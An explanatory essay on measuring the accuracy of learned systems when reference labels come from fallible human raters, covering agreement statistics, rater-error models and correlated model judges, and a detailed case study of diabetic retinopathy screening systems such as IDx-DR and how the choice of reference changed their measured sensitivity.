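# Evaluating learned systems when human judgement is the only reference

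## Reference labels and what accuracy against them means

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers collect many items, pair each with the answer they want, and let an algorithm adjust the program until its own answers come close. Spam filters are made this way, as are programs that look for disease in photographs, pick out documents for lawyers, translate text or grade essays. To measure how well the program works, developers run it on items they kept out of training and count how often its answers match the ones they want. They use separate items because a program can reproduce the answers it trained on without learning anything that applies to new items. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes this split between a training set and a testing set as the ordinary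 procedure.

A reference label is the wanted answer on a test item. Many people call it "ground truth", but this overstates its reliability, since in most cases a rater, expert or not, supplied the label by looking at the same photograph or reading the same text as the system. Raters get tired, misread instructions and differ in skill, and they sometimes disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. A reference is weak if it is partly wrong, disputed, incomplete, or only one of several acceptable answers. A score against a weak reference measures how well a system matches some people's answers, which is not necessarily how often it is right.

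### Where the weakness comes from

Sometimes a correct answer exists, but people don't always judge it correctly. The lining of a worker's lung either has thickened or has not, yet experienced radiologists looking at the same film still disagree. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in the labelling of satellite images. A more reliable method may exist, such as a biopsy, but doctors will not biopsy every patient just to improve the reference labels.

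In other cases people could judge each item well enough, but nobody can pay them to judge every item. Email is an example. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) knew of only one public collection of messages with both carefully checked labels and ordinary users' labels. The messages came from the energy company Enron and became public only because of a criminal investigation. Privacy normally prevents assessors from reading other people's mail, so evaluators use whatever labels they have, for instance by treating a message as legitimate if no user reported it as spam.

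A third source of weakness is that a question can have several good answers. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and if the reference holds only one, the others count as errors. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Dealing with imperfections in validation data* separates clear mistakes in human labels from disagreements that reflect other justifiable readings of the same material.

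Sometimes there is no fact beyond the judgement itself. Whether a comment is insulting depends entirely on how readers react to it. The machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng describes a borderline case in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*. Inspectors label photographs of phones as scratched or not. They all ignore scratches under 1 mm and count those over 3 mm, but they are inconsistent about those in between. Examining the phone more closely can't settle the length at which a scratch becomes a defect, so somebody has to choose one, say 1.5 mm. The inspectors then agree more often, which raises "human-level performance" even though they are no better at seeing scratches.

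It makes sense to talk about a system's true accuracy only when a right answer exists. The idea works fairly well for reading X-rays and detecting spam, but badly for translation. It works for detecting insults only after someone has set a rule for what counts as an insult or named the audience whose reaction decides it.

### Counting matches and misses

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays with perfect reference labels, 50 show disease. A system flags 60 of the X-rays, 40 of them correctly.

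| | Disease in reference | No disease in reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| System does not flag | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's label matches the reference, here 970 of 1,000, or 97%. Recall, usually called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of truly positive items that the system finds, 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, 40 of 60, or 67%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the system doesn't flag, 930 of 950, or about 98%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 95% accuracy on these films with a recall of zero, which is why people who look for rare things seldom rely on accuracy.

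Agreement is the same count of matches, made between two raters or between a rater and a system, without treating either side as correct. It has the same trouble with rare labels. Two raters who each mark 5% of films as positive, entirely at random, will both say "negative" on 0.95 × 0.95 of them and both say "positive" on 0.05 × 0.05, for a chance agreement of 90.5%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

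If the two raters agree on 95% of the films, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Kappa is this low because the raters agree on only half of the films that each marks positive. They disagree on 5% of all films, so each marks 2.5% positive that the other does not, and both mark the same 2.5% positive. At 90% agreement they would share no positives, and kappa would be slightly negative, at −0.05.

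Kappa falls when a condition is very rare or very common, even if the raters' error rates stay the same, so kappas from two different populations are hard to compare (Walter and Irwig, 1988, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*). Every measure of agreement also has a deeper limitation, which is that two raters who make the same mistake agree (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014, *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*). Two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have perfect agreement and a kappa of 1.

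### What a score against a flawed reference allows

Let *a* be the system's true accuracy and *r* the accuracy of the reference, on a task with two possible labels. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in the reference on some item makes a mistake by the system there neither more nor less likely. The two match when both are right, which has probability *a·r*. They also match when both are wrong, because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. So

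measured accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the system and the reference labels are both 95% accurate, the measured accuracy is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%, so a system that errs on 5% of items appears to err on 9.5%. A perfect system scores *r*, or 95%, which is its ceiling against this reference (graded scores, such as essay marks, have ceilings too). A machine can therefore score higher than the rate at which raters agree with one another, contrary to a common rule of thumb. Two independent raters who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of items, while a perfect system would match either of them on 95%.

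Someone who knows *r* can solve the formula for *a*. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, used this to ask how many cheaply labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. For a system and labels that are each 95% accurate, it is a little over two by direct calculation. If independence held, weak reference labels would be only a minor problem.

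The assumption that the system's errors are independent of the reference's often fails, and we can then conclude much less from the score. Suppose a system scores 95% against a reference that is itself 95% correct. In every hundred items, the system disagrees with the reference on five, and the reference is wrong on five. If these are the same five items, the system has corrected every error in the reference and its true accuracy is 100%. If the two sets don't overlap, the system has repeated all five of the reference's errors and added five of its own, so its true accuracy is 90%. The measured score rises when the system repeats the reference's errors and falls when it corrects them. True accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 90% to 100%, and using the formula for independent errors to estimate it from these numbers gives 100%, the top of that range.

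For very accurate systems, the range of possible measured error rates can be wider than the true error rate. Cormack and Kołcz report that people sorting mail misclassify 3% to 7% of messages, while the best filters, tested on carefully checked labels, misclassified less than 0.5%. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could have a measured rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1% could measure anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter could have the lower measured rate.

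Measured recall and specificity can be wrong in the same way. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs a case in which a fifth of patients have the disease and the reference test detects only half of them, with no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity (recall) of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' misses are independent, but 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. The new test's true specificity is 90%, but it measures 82% in the first case and 84% in the second, because the reference labels half of the sick patients healthy and the new test's correct detections among them count as false positives.

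Knowing something about how the system's errors coincide with the reference's narrows the range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) defines a "tendency to wrongly agree" to mean that when the reference is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to be wrong as right. In the 95% example, the system would then repeat at least half of the reference's errors. Its true accuracy would lie between 90% and 95%, so the measured figure would be either exact or too high. I think this is the natural worry about any system trained on labels from the same raters who labelled the test data.

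All of this is separate from sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of items. A score of 95% on 400 randomly chosen items has a margin of about ±2 points (1.96 times the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 400). Testing on 1,600 items would halve that margin, while better labels would barely change it. The range from 90% to 100% would narrow with better labels, but not with a million more items that have the same kind of labels.

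Published error bars usually cover sampling error alone. Goldberg, in *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, simulated what that does. The true share of positive items was 70%, and judges recognised 90% of the positives and 95% of the negatives. On samples of 1,000 items the judges' figure averaged 64%, with error bars of ±3 points that missed the truth. Goldberg's remedy is to have trusted experts re-judge a subset, estimate from it the judges' accuracy on positive items (q₊) and on negative items (q₋), and correct the judged share p_J:

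p = (p_J + q₋ − 1) / (q₊ + q₋ − 1)

For this correction to work on a system's measured accuracy, "positive" has to mean "the system's answer was right". Shared errors then don't bias the result, because the experts measure how often the judges are wrong both when this system is right and when it is wrong. The correction widens the error bars and requires experts who reliably know the answer.

### Estimating rater error from repeated labels

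Often there are no such experts, only several fallible raters who labelled the same items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates anyway. They were concerned with patient records, and in one data set five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

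The model assumes that each item has an unknown true class and that each rater has a table of probabilities for answering B when the truth is A, for every pair of classes A and B. Estimation starts from a rough guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote, and computes each rater's error rates as if that guess were correct. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each class for each item, giving more weight to reliable raters, and re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities. These last two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

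Accounting for category frequencies and raters' error rates can overturn a majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. When the true category is 1, the first two raters correctly answer 1 in 75% and 65% of cases, and the third wrongly answers 2 in 10%. When it is 2, the first two wrongly answer 1 in 40% and 30% of cases, and the third correctly answers 2 in 80%. Multiplying each category's frequency by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives an 11% probability that the item belongs to category 1, despite the two votes for it.

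Estimating raters' error rates from yes-or-no labels, without a known correct answer, takes at least three raters. Each rater has two unknown error rates, and the share of positives is also unknown, so two raters give five unknowns but only three independent counts. Three raters give seven of each. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lung lining. The radiologists were unanimous on 1,547 films, or 91%. By the model's estimates, they still missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases, though these estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points. Most of the unanimous readings were of the many men who had no thickening.

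The method assumes that raters err independently once the true class is fixed. Walter and Irwig doubt this for clinicians with similar training, who are likely to misjudge the same borderline patients. Shared mistakes increase agreement, which makes the raters appear more accurate and the estimated error rates too low. The second radiologist, who had the worst figures, may have been less accurate, may have used different criteria, or may only look worse because the other two made the same mistakes. Data from three raters cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the estimates use all seven counts. Adding a fourth rater leaves some counts for testing the independence assumption, though the test would not be very powerful.

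The method is still in use. *AGORA* (2026) compares it with a new way of combining model judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs in place of people. Independence is even less plausible for model judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists shared training text, similar architectures and reused prompts among the reasons.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference was the majority answer of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, allowing for some items being harder than others, their majority vote would have matched the reference about 94% of the time. It matched 72.0% of the time, and the best single model reached 71.8%.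 All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Across four data sets, Dawid and Skene's method and a simpler weighting by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with a human majority on a task where people themselves often split, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that the models have in common. In that case the models would be better judges than these scores suggest, but their judgements would still not be independent.

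### Certifying that a system beats its raters

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, argue that a system can be shown to be more accurate than people even when people supplied every label and the true labels are unknown. Their method puts an upper limit on the raters' accuracy and a lower limit on the system's.

The raters' limit comes from their agreement. Two raters match at least whenever both are right. Assume that raters are positively correlated, so that one being right makes it no less likely that another is. Then the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all pairs, this means that the square of the average rater's accuracy cannot exceed the average agreement. Raters who agree on 90.5% of items can be at most about 95.1% accurate on average. (The strict version of the bound also counts each rater's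 agreement with themselves, which loosens it when raters are few.)

The lower limit on the system's accuracy is its ordinary score against the raters' combined label, usually a majority vote. This requires one more assumption, that when the combined label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit on the raters' accuracy by more than sampling error, the system is more accurate than a rater picked at random. This is what "superhuman" means here, and it is a modest claim when the raters are crowdworkers.

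On a test of 10,000 sentence pairs with five raters each, the raters' limit was 87.9% (90.4% in the strict version), and a language model from 2020 scored 91.9%. Xu and colleagues calculated 99.99% confidence that the model beat the average rater. On a test of whether a text was positive or negative, with three raters and only 1,821 items, the limit was 93.9%. One system scored 94.9%, but the method could give no assurance that it beat the average rater. Another scored 97.1%, which gave a confidence of 62%. On a similar test with five grades of sentiment, no system reached the raters' limit.

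For a given measured accuracy, the true accuracy depends on how often the system is right on the items the reference labels wrongly. With two labels, it is right on these items whenever it disagrees with the reference. If we assume it gets at least half of them right, a measured accuracy of 95% against a 95%-correct reference means a true accuracy of 95% or more, and if we assume it gets at most half right, the true accuracy is 95% or less.

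Xu and colleagues checked this on artificial pictures, where the task was to name the most common colour or shape and the true answer could be found by counting. Ten crowdworkers labelled 100 pictures for each task. On the pictures that the majority got wrong, the systems were right between 58% and 100% of the time. This is encouraging, but such pictures were only a fraction of the 100, and the systems had trained on generated images, presumably with correct labels. A system trained on crowdworkers' labels may have learned their mistakes too. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small number of true labels wherever possible to test the assumptions. The sample has to include items on which the system and the reference agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss the errors they share.

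## Grading eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, but Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. A program that grades eye photographs in a family doctor's office could reach people who never see an eye specialist.

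A common scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Disease is mild if the only signs are microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Bleeding into the retina makes the disease at least moderate. In proliferative disease, new, fragile vessels grow. "Referable" disease usually means moderate or worse, or swelling of the macula, the part of the retina used for sharp central vision. This threshold is used because American ophthalmologists recommend yearly checks for people with no or mild disease and earlier follow-up for everyone else.

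Most of these grades concern physical facts. A red dot in a photograph is a microaneurysm, a small haemorrhage or a speck of dust on the lens, whatever anyone thinks it is. But the dots are faint, and doctors often disagree about them. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 between graders.

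### Adjudication and what it found

In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a neural network for detecting referable retinopathy. The program learned from labelled images which visual features matter. Ophthalmologists graded the photographs independently, and their majority decision was the reference label. The following year Krause and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team, examined how much that choice of reference mattered.

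Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 new photographs. They then discussed every photograph on which they had differed, partly in writing and partly face to face, until all three agreed on a grade. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the set but took no part in the discussions. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, 210 showed moderate or worse disease by the specialists' final consensus. Measured against that consensus, the graders and Google's improved system performed as follows.

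| | Sensitivity (moderate or worse) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, singly | 74–82% | 99% |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88% | 99% |
| Ophthalmologists, singly | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 84% | 98% |
| Google's improved system | 97% | 92% |

Single doctors missed about a quarter of the cases and rarely raised a false alarm. Voting helped, but the specialists' own majority vote still missed 25 of the 210 cases, and in 22 of those the majority grade was "no retinopathy". The panel discussed only photographs on which its members differed, so in each of the 22 one specialist must have seen something that the other two had not. Voting works badly for faint signs like these because two people who overlook a lesion outvote the one who notices it, whereas in a discussion that person can point it out.

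A specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority decision differed from the consensus by at least one grade. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of these disagreements, and confusion between lesions and artefacts such as dust explained 20%. Another 16% were about whether a dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

Some of the disagreement was about how to apply the grading criteria rather than what was in the picture. For instance, the written definitions did not settle whether an eye with numerous haemorrhages near the centre was moderate or severe, so the specialists had to agree on sharper definitions as they went. They had also used different distances from the centre of the retina when judging possible macular swelling. Like the inspectors who needed a minimum length for a scratch, they were partly choosing a rule. All three said afterwards that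 they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

Adjudication does not correct mistakes that all the graders share, because the panel does not revisit photographs on which they agree. A different panel might also have drawn the boundaries between grades differently, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels as useful future work. Adjudication is also expensive, so they used it sparingly. Their training set had more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, and they adjudicated 3,737 others (equal to 0.22% of the training set) to choose between versions of the model. Together with the 1,958 test photographs, these were enough to improve the system and measure the improvement.

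Krause and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, a rebuilt version of the 2016 model had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against their adjudicated grades. The improved model's AUC was 0.986 against both. Using the majority vote, the weaker reference, therefore made the older model look better and the improvement look smaller.

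The effect was larger for mild or worse disease. Sharper images raised the model's AUC by about 0.01 when it was scored against the majority vote, but by about 0.03 (from 0.952 to 0.984) when it was scored against the adjudicated grades. A microaneurysm could fill a single pixel or less in the 2016 model's images, which were 299 pixels across, but it fills about seven in an image 779 pixels across. Detecting microaneurysms does little to raise a model's score if the people who voted on the labels overlooked them.

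The system's advantage in sensitivity also came partly from its developers setting it to flag images readily, which reduced its specificity to 92%, well below the doctors'. On the full five-grade scale, its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.84, about the same as a single ophthalmologist's. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports a similar pattern in a study of Indigenous Australians. Against a three-person adjudication panel, the system's sensitivity was 98.0% and a single retina specialist's was 87.1%, but the specialist's specificity was slightly higher.

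### The IDx-DR trial

Krause and colleagues' photographs came from an existing screening service. To sell a system that makes the decision without a doctor, a company has to show that it works in the clinics where people will use it. In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues tested one such system, IDx-DR, at ten American primary care practices on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The system's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

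For the reference, a certified photographer took a separate set of wide-angle stereoscopic photographs of each participant, covering more than twice the area of retina in the images IDx-DR analysed. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses light to measure the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the system's results, and their majority vote set the reference grade. A participant counted as positive if at least one eye had "more than mild" retinopathy or macular swelling.

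Of the 819 participants with usable results from both IDx-DR and the reference grading, 198 had the target condition, and IDx-DR found 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. To gather enough cases, the investigators had recruited some participants because their blood sugar was poorly controlled. The main analysis adjusted the specificity for this and gave a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The system flagged all 16 people with proliferative disease.

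An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues think much of the drop came from the change in reference. In the laboratory, experts had labelled the same photographs the system read, so neither could find disease outside the frame or swelling that only a stereoscopic view would show. The novice photographers and the less selected patients probably lowered sensitivity as well.

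IDx-DR also reported insufficient image quality for 33 of the 852 people with a reference grade (4%), even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of the 33 had the target condition. The published sensitivity and specificity exclude these people, but under the device's instructions, clinic staff should retest or refer them. If all 33 are referred, the unadjusted sensitivity rises from 87.4% to 88.0%, and the specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3% because 23 people without the condition become false positives.

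### Why the goals were 85% and 82.5%

The investigators had agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The system exceeded both, and in April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first medical device to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation.

The formal statistical test set lower thresholds than the goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The designers used the higher goals as assumed values when they calculated how many participants they needed. The confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so the trial gives strong evidence that the true figure is above 75% but not that it is above 85%. The evidence on specificity is stronger because the whole interval lies above 82.5%.

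The FDA's summary of its decision, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR* (2018), attributes the goals only to expected enrolment and "prespecified regulatory requirements", and the trial report uses nearly the same words. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FDA led a Delphi process, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Clinical experts from several countries arrived at 80% for both measures. Subtracting margins of 5 and 2.5 points gives the 75% and 77.5% that the trial had to rule out, and adding the same margins gives 85% and 82.5%. The goals probably came from this calculation, though neither the trial report nor the FDA's summary contains it. If so, expert judgement determined the acceptable error rate as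 well as the reference labels.

The FDA's reasons for accepting the risks are clearer. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a patient the system misses will probably have another chance to be diagnosed at the next screening. A false alarm sends someone to an eye examination that guidelines already recommend every year. Existing care also missed many cases. Many patients had no examination at all, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of reference.

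These reasons are specific to the disease, but other researchers have borrowed the numbers. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy (SMART)* describes 85% and 82.5% as cut-offs that the FDA mandates for retinopathy software. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* cites the IDx-DR trial to justify requiring 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity from systems that sort patients' messages by urgency. An urgent message may need attention the same day, whereas a missed case of moderate retinopathy can often wait until the next screening.

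The FDA's rule for retinal diagnostic software sets no minimum performance figure. It requires makers to test the software under the expected conditions of use and to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals. Performance goals have varied between products. For AEYE-DS, a competing system, they were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022).

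### What the figures mean for patients

Sensitivity and specificity describe groups whose true condition is already known. A patient who receives a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability is called the positive predictive value, or precision, for a positive result and the negative predictive value for a negative result. Both predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

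Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 10% have referable disease, with a system that has 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity. It finds 87 of the 100 cases and misses 13. Of the 900 healthy people, it wrongly flags 9%, or 81. A positive result is then right in 87 of 168 cases, or 52%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, other populations give quite different figures:

| Prevalence | Cases found per 1,000 | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
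|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 88 | 16% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 81 | 52% | 98.4% |
| 24% | 209 | 31 | 68 | 75% | 95.7% |

The last row is close to the IDx-DR trial, where 24% of participants had the target condition and 73% of positive results were correct. A clinic with healthier patients would see a lower share, even if the system worked exactly as well there. (It may not work as well, since accuracy can fall at new sites.)

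### Choosing a threshold from costs

Most such systems calculate a score for each patient and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more disease and raises more false alarms. If the score is a probability of disease, *p*, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Referring a patient has an average cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and not referring has an average cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Referral is the cheaper choice when

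p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should refer any patient whose chance of disease is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, even though a patient just above that threshold is very probably healthy.

The same rule shows when to follow a yes-or-no result. In the clinic with 10% prevalence, a person with a negative result still has a 1.6% chance of disease (13 in 832). This is below the 4.8% threshold for referral, so it makes sense not to refer them. In the IDx-DR trial, the chance was 4.3% (25 in 581), only just below the threshold. With 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, the chance of disease after a negative result exceeds 4.8% once prevalence is above about 26%. With this threshold, a clinic with that much disease would do better to skip the test and send everybody to an eye specialist.

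Weighting some errors more heavily than others can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. In Krause and colleagues' study, one ophthalmologist had a sensitivity of 74.9% and a specificity of 97.9%, and the improved system had 97.1% and 92.3%. At 10% prevalence, the ophthalmologist's accuracy would be 95.6% and the system's 92.8%. But if a miss is weighted 20 and a false alarm 1, the ophthalmologist's weighted errors total 521 per 1,000 patients and the system's total 127.

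The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and the FDA published no such ratio for IDx-DR. The rule also needs probabilities that are right on average, so that about 5% of patients with a score of 5% have the disease. If a developer fits the probabilities to labels that miss one case in eight, as the specialists' majority vote did, the probabilities will tend to be too low, and a threshold of 4.8% will refer too few people.

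### One system, two sensitivities

The 2024 paper by Abràmoff and colleagues gives an unusually direct measurement of how the choice of reference affects a score. They tested a new version of the IDx-DR software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye and covers less of the retina. Readers at the Wisconsin centre produced two sets of reference labels for the same eyes, one from the handheld photographs alone and one from wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans, as in the first trial.

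The system's sensitivity was 97.3% against the labels from the handheld photographs, but 79.6% against the fuller examination. The first figure measures how well the software reads a photograph, while the second, which is the one patients need, measures how much of the disease in these eyes it finds. Expert readers grading the handheld photographs found only 67.2% of the disease that the fuller examination revealed. The system missed 14 of 60 eyes with disease that threatened sight, and the experts reading the same photographs missed all 14 too, mainly because the damage lay outside the picture. If the labels had come from those photographs alone, these misses would not have been counted as errors.

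Published accuracy figures are hard to compare without knowing which kind of reference each one used. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* pools ten real-world studies with 45,785 patients and reports a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 92.0% against trained human graders. The sensitivity is higher than the 87% in the IDx-DR trial, but that doesn't mean the systems were better.

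Another advantage of the fuller examination is its known connection with what later happens to patients, which agreement between readers can't establish. In older studies, about 18.5% of untreated people at or above the "more than mild" line developed proliferative disease within three years, compared with at most 1.8% of those below it.

The handheld version's per-patient sensitivity was 81.5%, enough to rule out 75%, the same minimum as before, but below the original goal of 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the loss is worth accepting because the number of cases found in a population also depends on the share of people who get tested and the share of tests that give a usable result. They calculate that the cheaper system would find more disease than the original if it reached at least 7% more people. That is plausible for a cheap camera, but they had not yet measured how many more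 people it would reach.

Reading centres remain the usual reference for American approvals. The trial of EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, had 655 participants and used the Wisconsin centre's grades as its reference (Innolitics, 2020). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients, also against expert review at a reading centre. New reference examinations are expensive, so developers reuse old ones. In 2022 the FDA accepted an updated IDx-DR based on a new analysis of data from the 2017 participants (Innolitics, *IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022).

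### Scoring against uncertain diagnoses

Some images can't be given one trustworthy label, even through discussion or a better vote. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses. It distinguishes uncertainty that comes from the raters, which more or better raters can reduce, from uncertainty that comes from the photograph, which may not contain enough information. The usual procedure merges the rankings, takes the top diagnosis as the truth and discards both kinds of uncertainty.

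Stutz and colleagues include the uncertainty in the score. From the dermatologists' answers, they calculate a range of plausible probabilities for each condition, draw many samples from that range, and note which condition is most probable in each sample. A system's credit for a case is the share of samples in which its answer is the most probable condition. As a simplified example, suppose only two conditions are possible, and two doctors choose eczema while a third chooses psoriasis. If every split of probability between the two was equally plausible before the doctors answered, eczema is most probable in 69% of samples, so a system that answers "eczema" earns 0.69 instead of 1. If the evaluator trusts the doctors more and counts each opinion three times, the same answer earns 0.83.

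It is hard to determine from the data how far to trust the raters, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of trust levels. Accuracy varied by several percentage points across these levels, enough to affect which model looked best, and the standard procedure had substantially overestimated performance. The problem also affects systems that express doubt by listing several possible diagnoses. A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023), examines lists designed to include the right diagnosis 72% of the time, as judged by voted labels. When compared with the experts' actual opinions, the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average.

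A simpler approach is to report results separately for clear and disputed cases. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that a new expert will choose the majority's label about as often as the existing experts did. If three of five radiologists agree on each image, another radiologist should match the majority about 60% of the time, and the chance of matching it on at least 80 of 100 such images is about 1 in 60,000. If nine in ten agree, that chance is 99%. Three other radiologists did roughly as predicted on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, averaging 63% accuracy on the films with a three-to-two split and 95% on the unanimous ones.

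A good reader and a poor one can get similar scores on disputed films. In one task, readers had to say whether a film showed a medical device such as a tube or a pacemaker. On films where the five radiologists had split three to two, the additional radiologists scored 67% and Google's Gemini 3 scored 62%. On the 345 unanimous films, they scored 98% and Gemini 3 scored 72%. The gap is less certain for recognising an enlarged heart, because only about six of the unanimous films showed one. On that task, Gemini 3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to the radiologists' over all films (0.66 against 0.68) but much lower on the unanimous ones (0.35 against 0.70).

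Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results by level of agreement whenever experts score poorly, and stating how many items fall in each group. The advice is sound, but the photographs that doctors grade unanimously are mostly easy, so success on them is weak evidence about the hard cases for which a doctor might want help. A system can also score above 60% on the disputed photographs, because it can predict the majority's answer better than a single doctor does.

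Both methods need each rater's separate answers, which published data sets do not always preserve. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists on a public collection of skin photographs. All three dermatologists had judged the images gradable in 318 cases, but the researchers could reconstruct who had given which diagnoses in only 78 of them. Those 78 were not typical, because the dermatologists had listed more possible conditions for them, and with less confidence, than for the 240 excluded cases.

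## Detecting tumours in slides from unfamiliar hospitals

A measured accuracy describes how a system performs on data like its test data. Under distribution shift, when the data a system is used on differs from the data it learned from, it can be much less accurate even if every reference label is correct. Cancer pathology is a well-studied example. Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope to find out whether breast cancer has spread to a patient's lymph nodes. The tissue is almost colourless, so a laboratory first stains it with dyes. Increasingly, laboratories also scan the stained slides. Stains, procedures and scanners differ between laboratories, so the same tissue can look pale pink at one hospital and deep purple at another.

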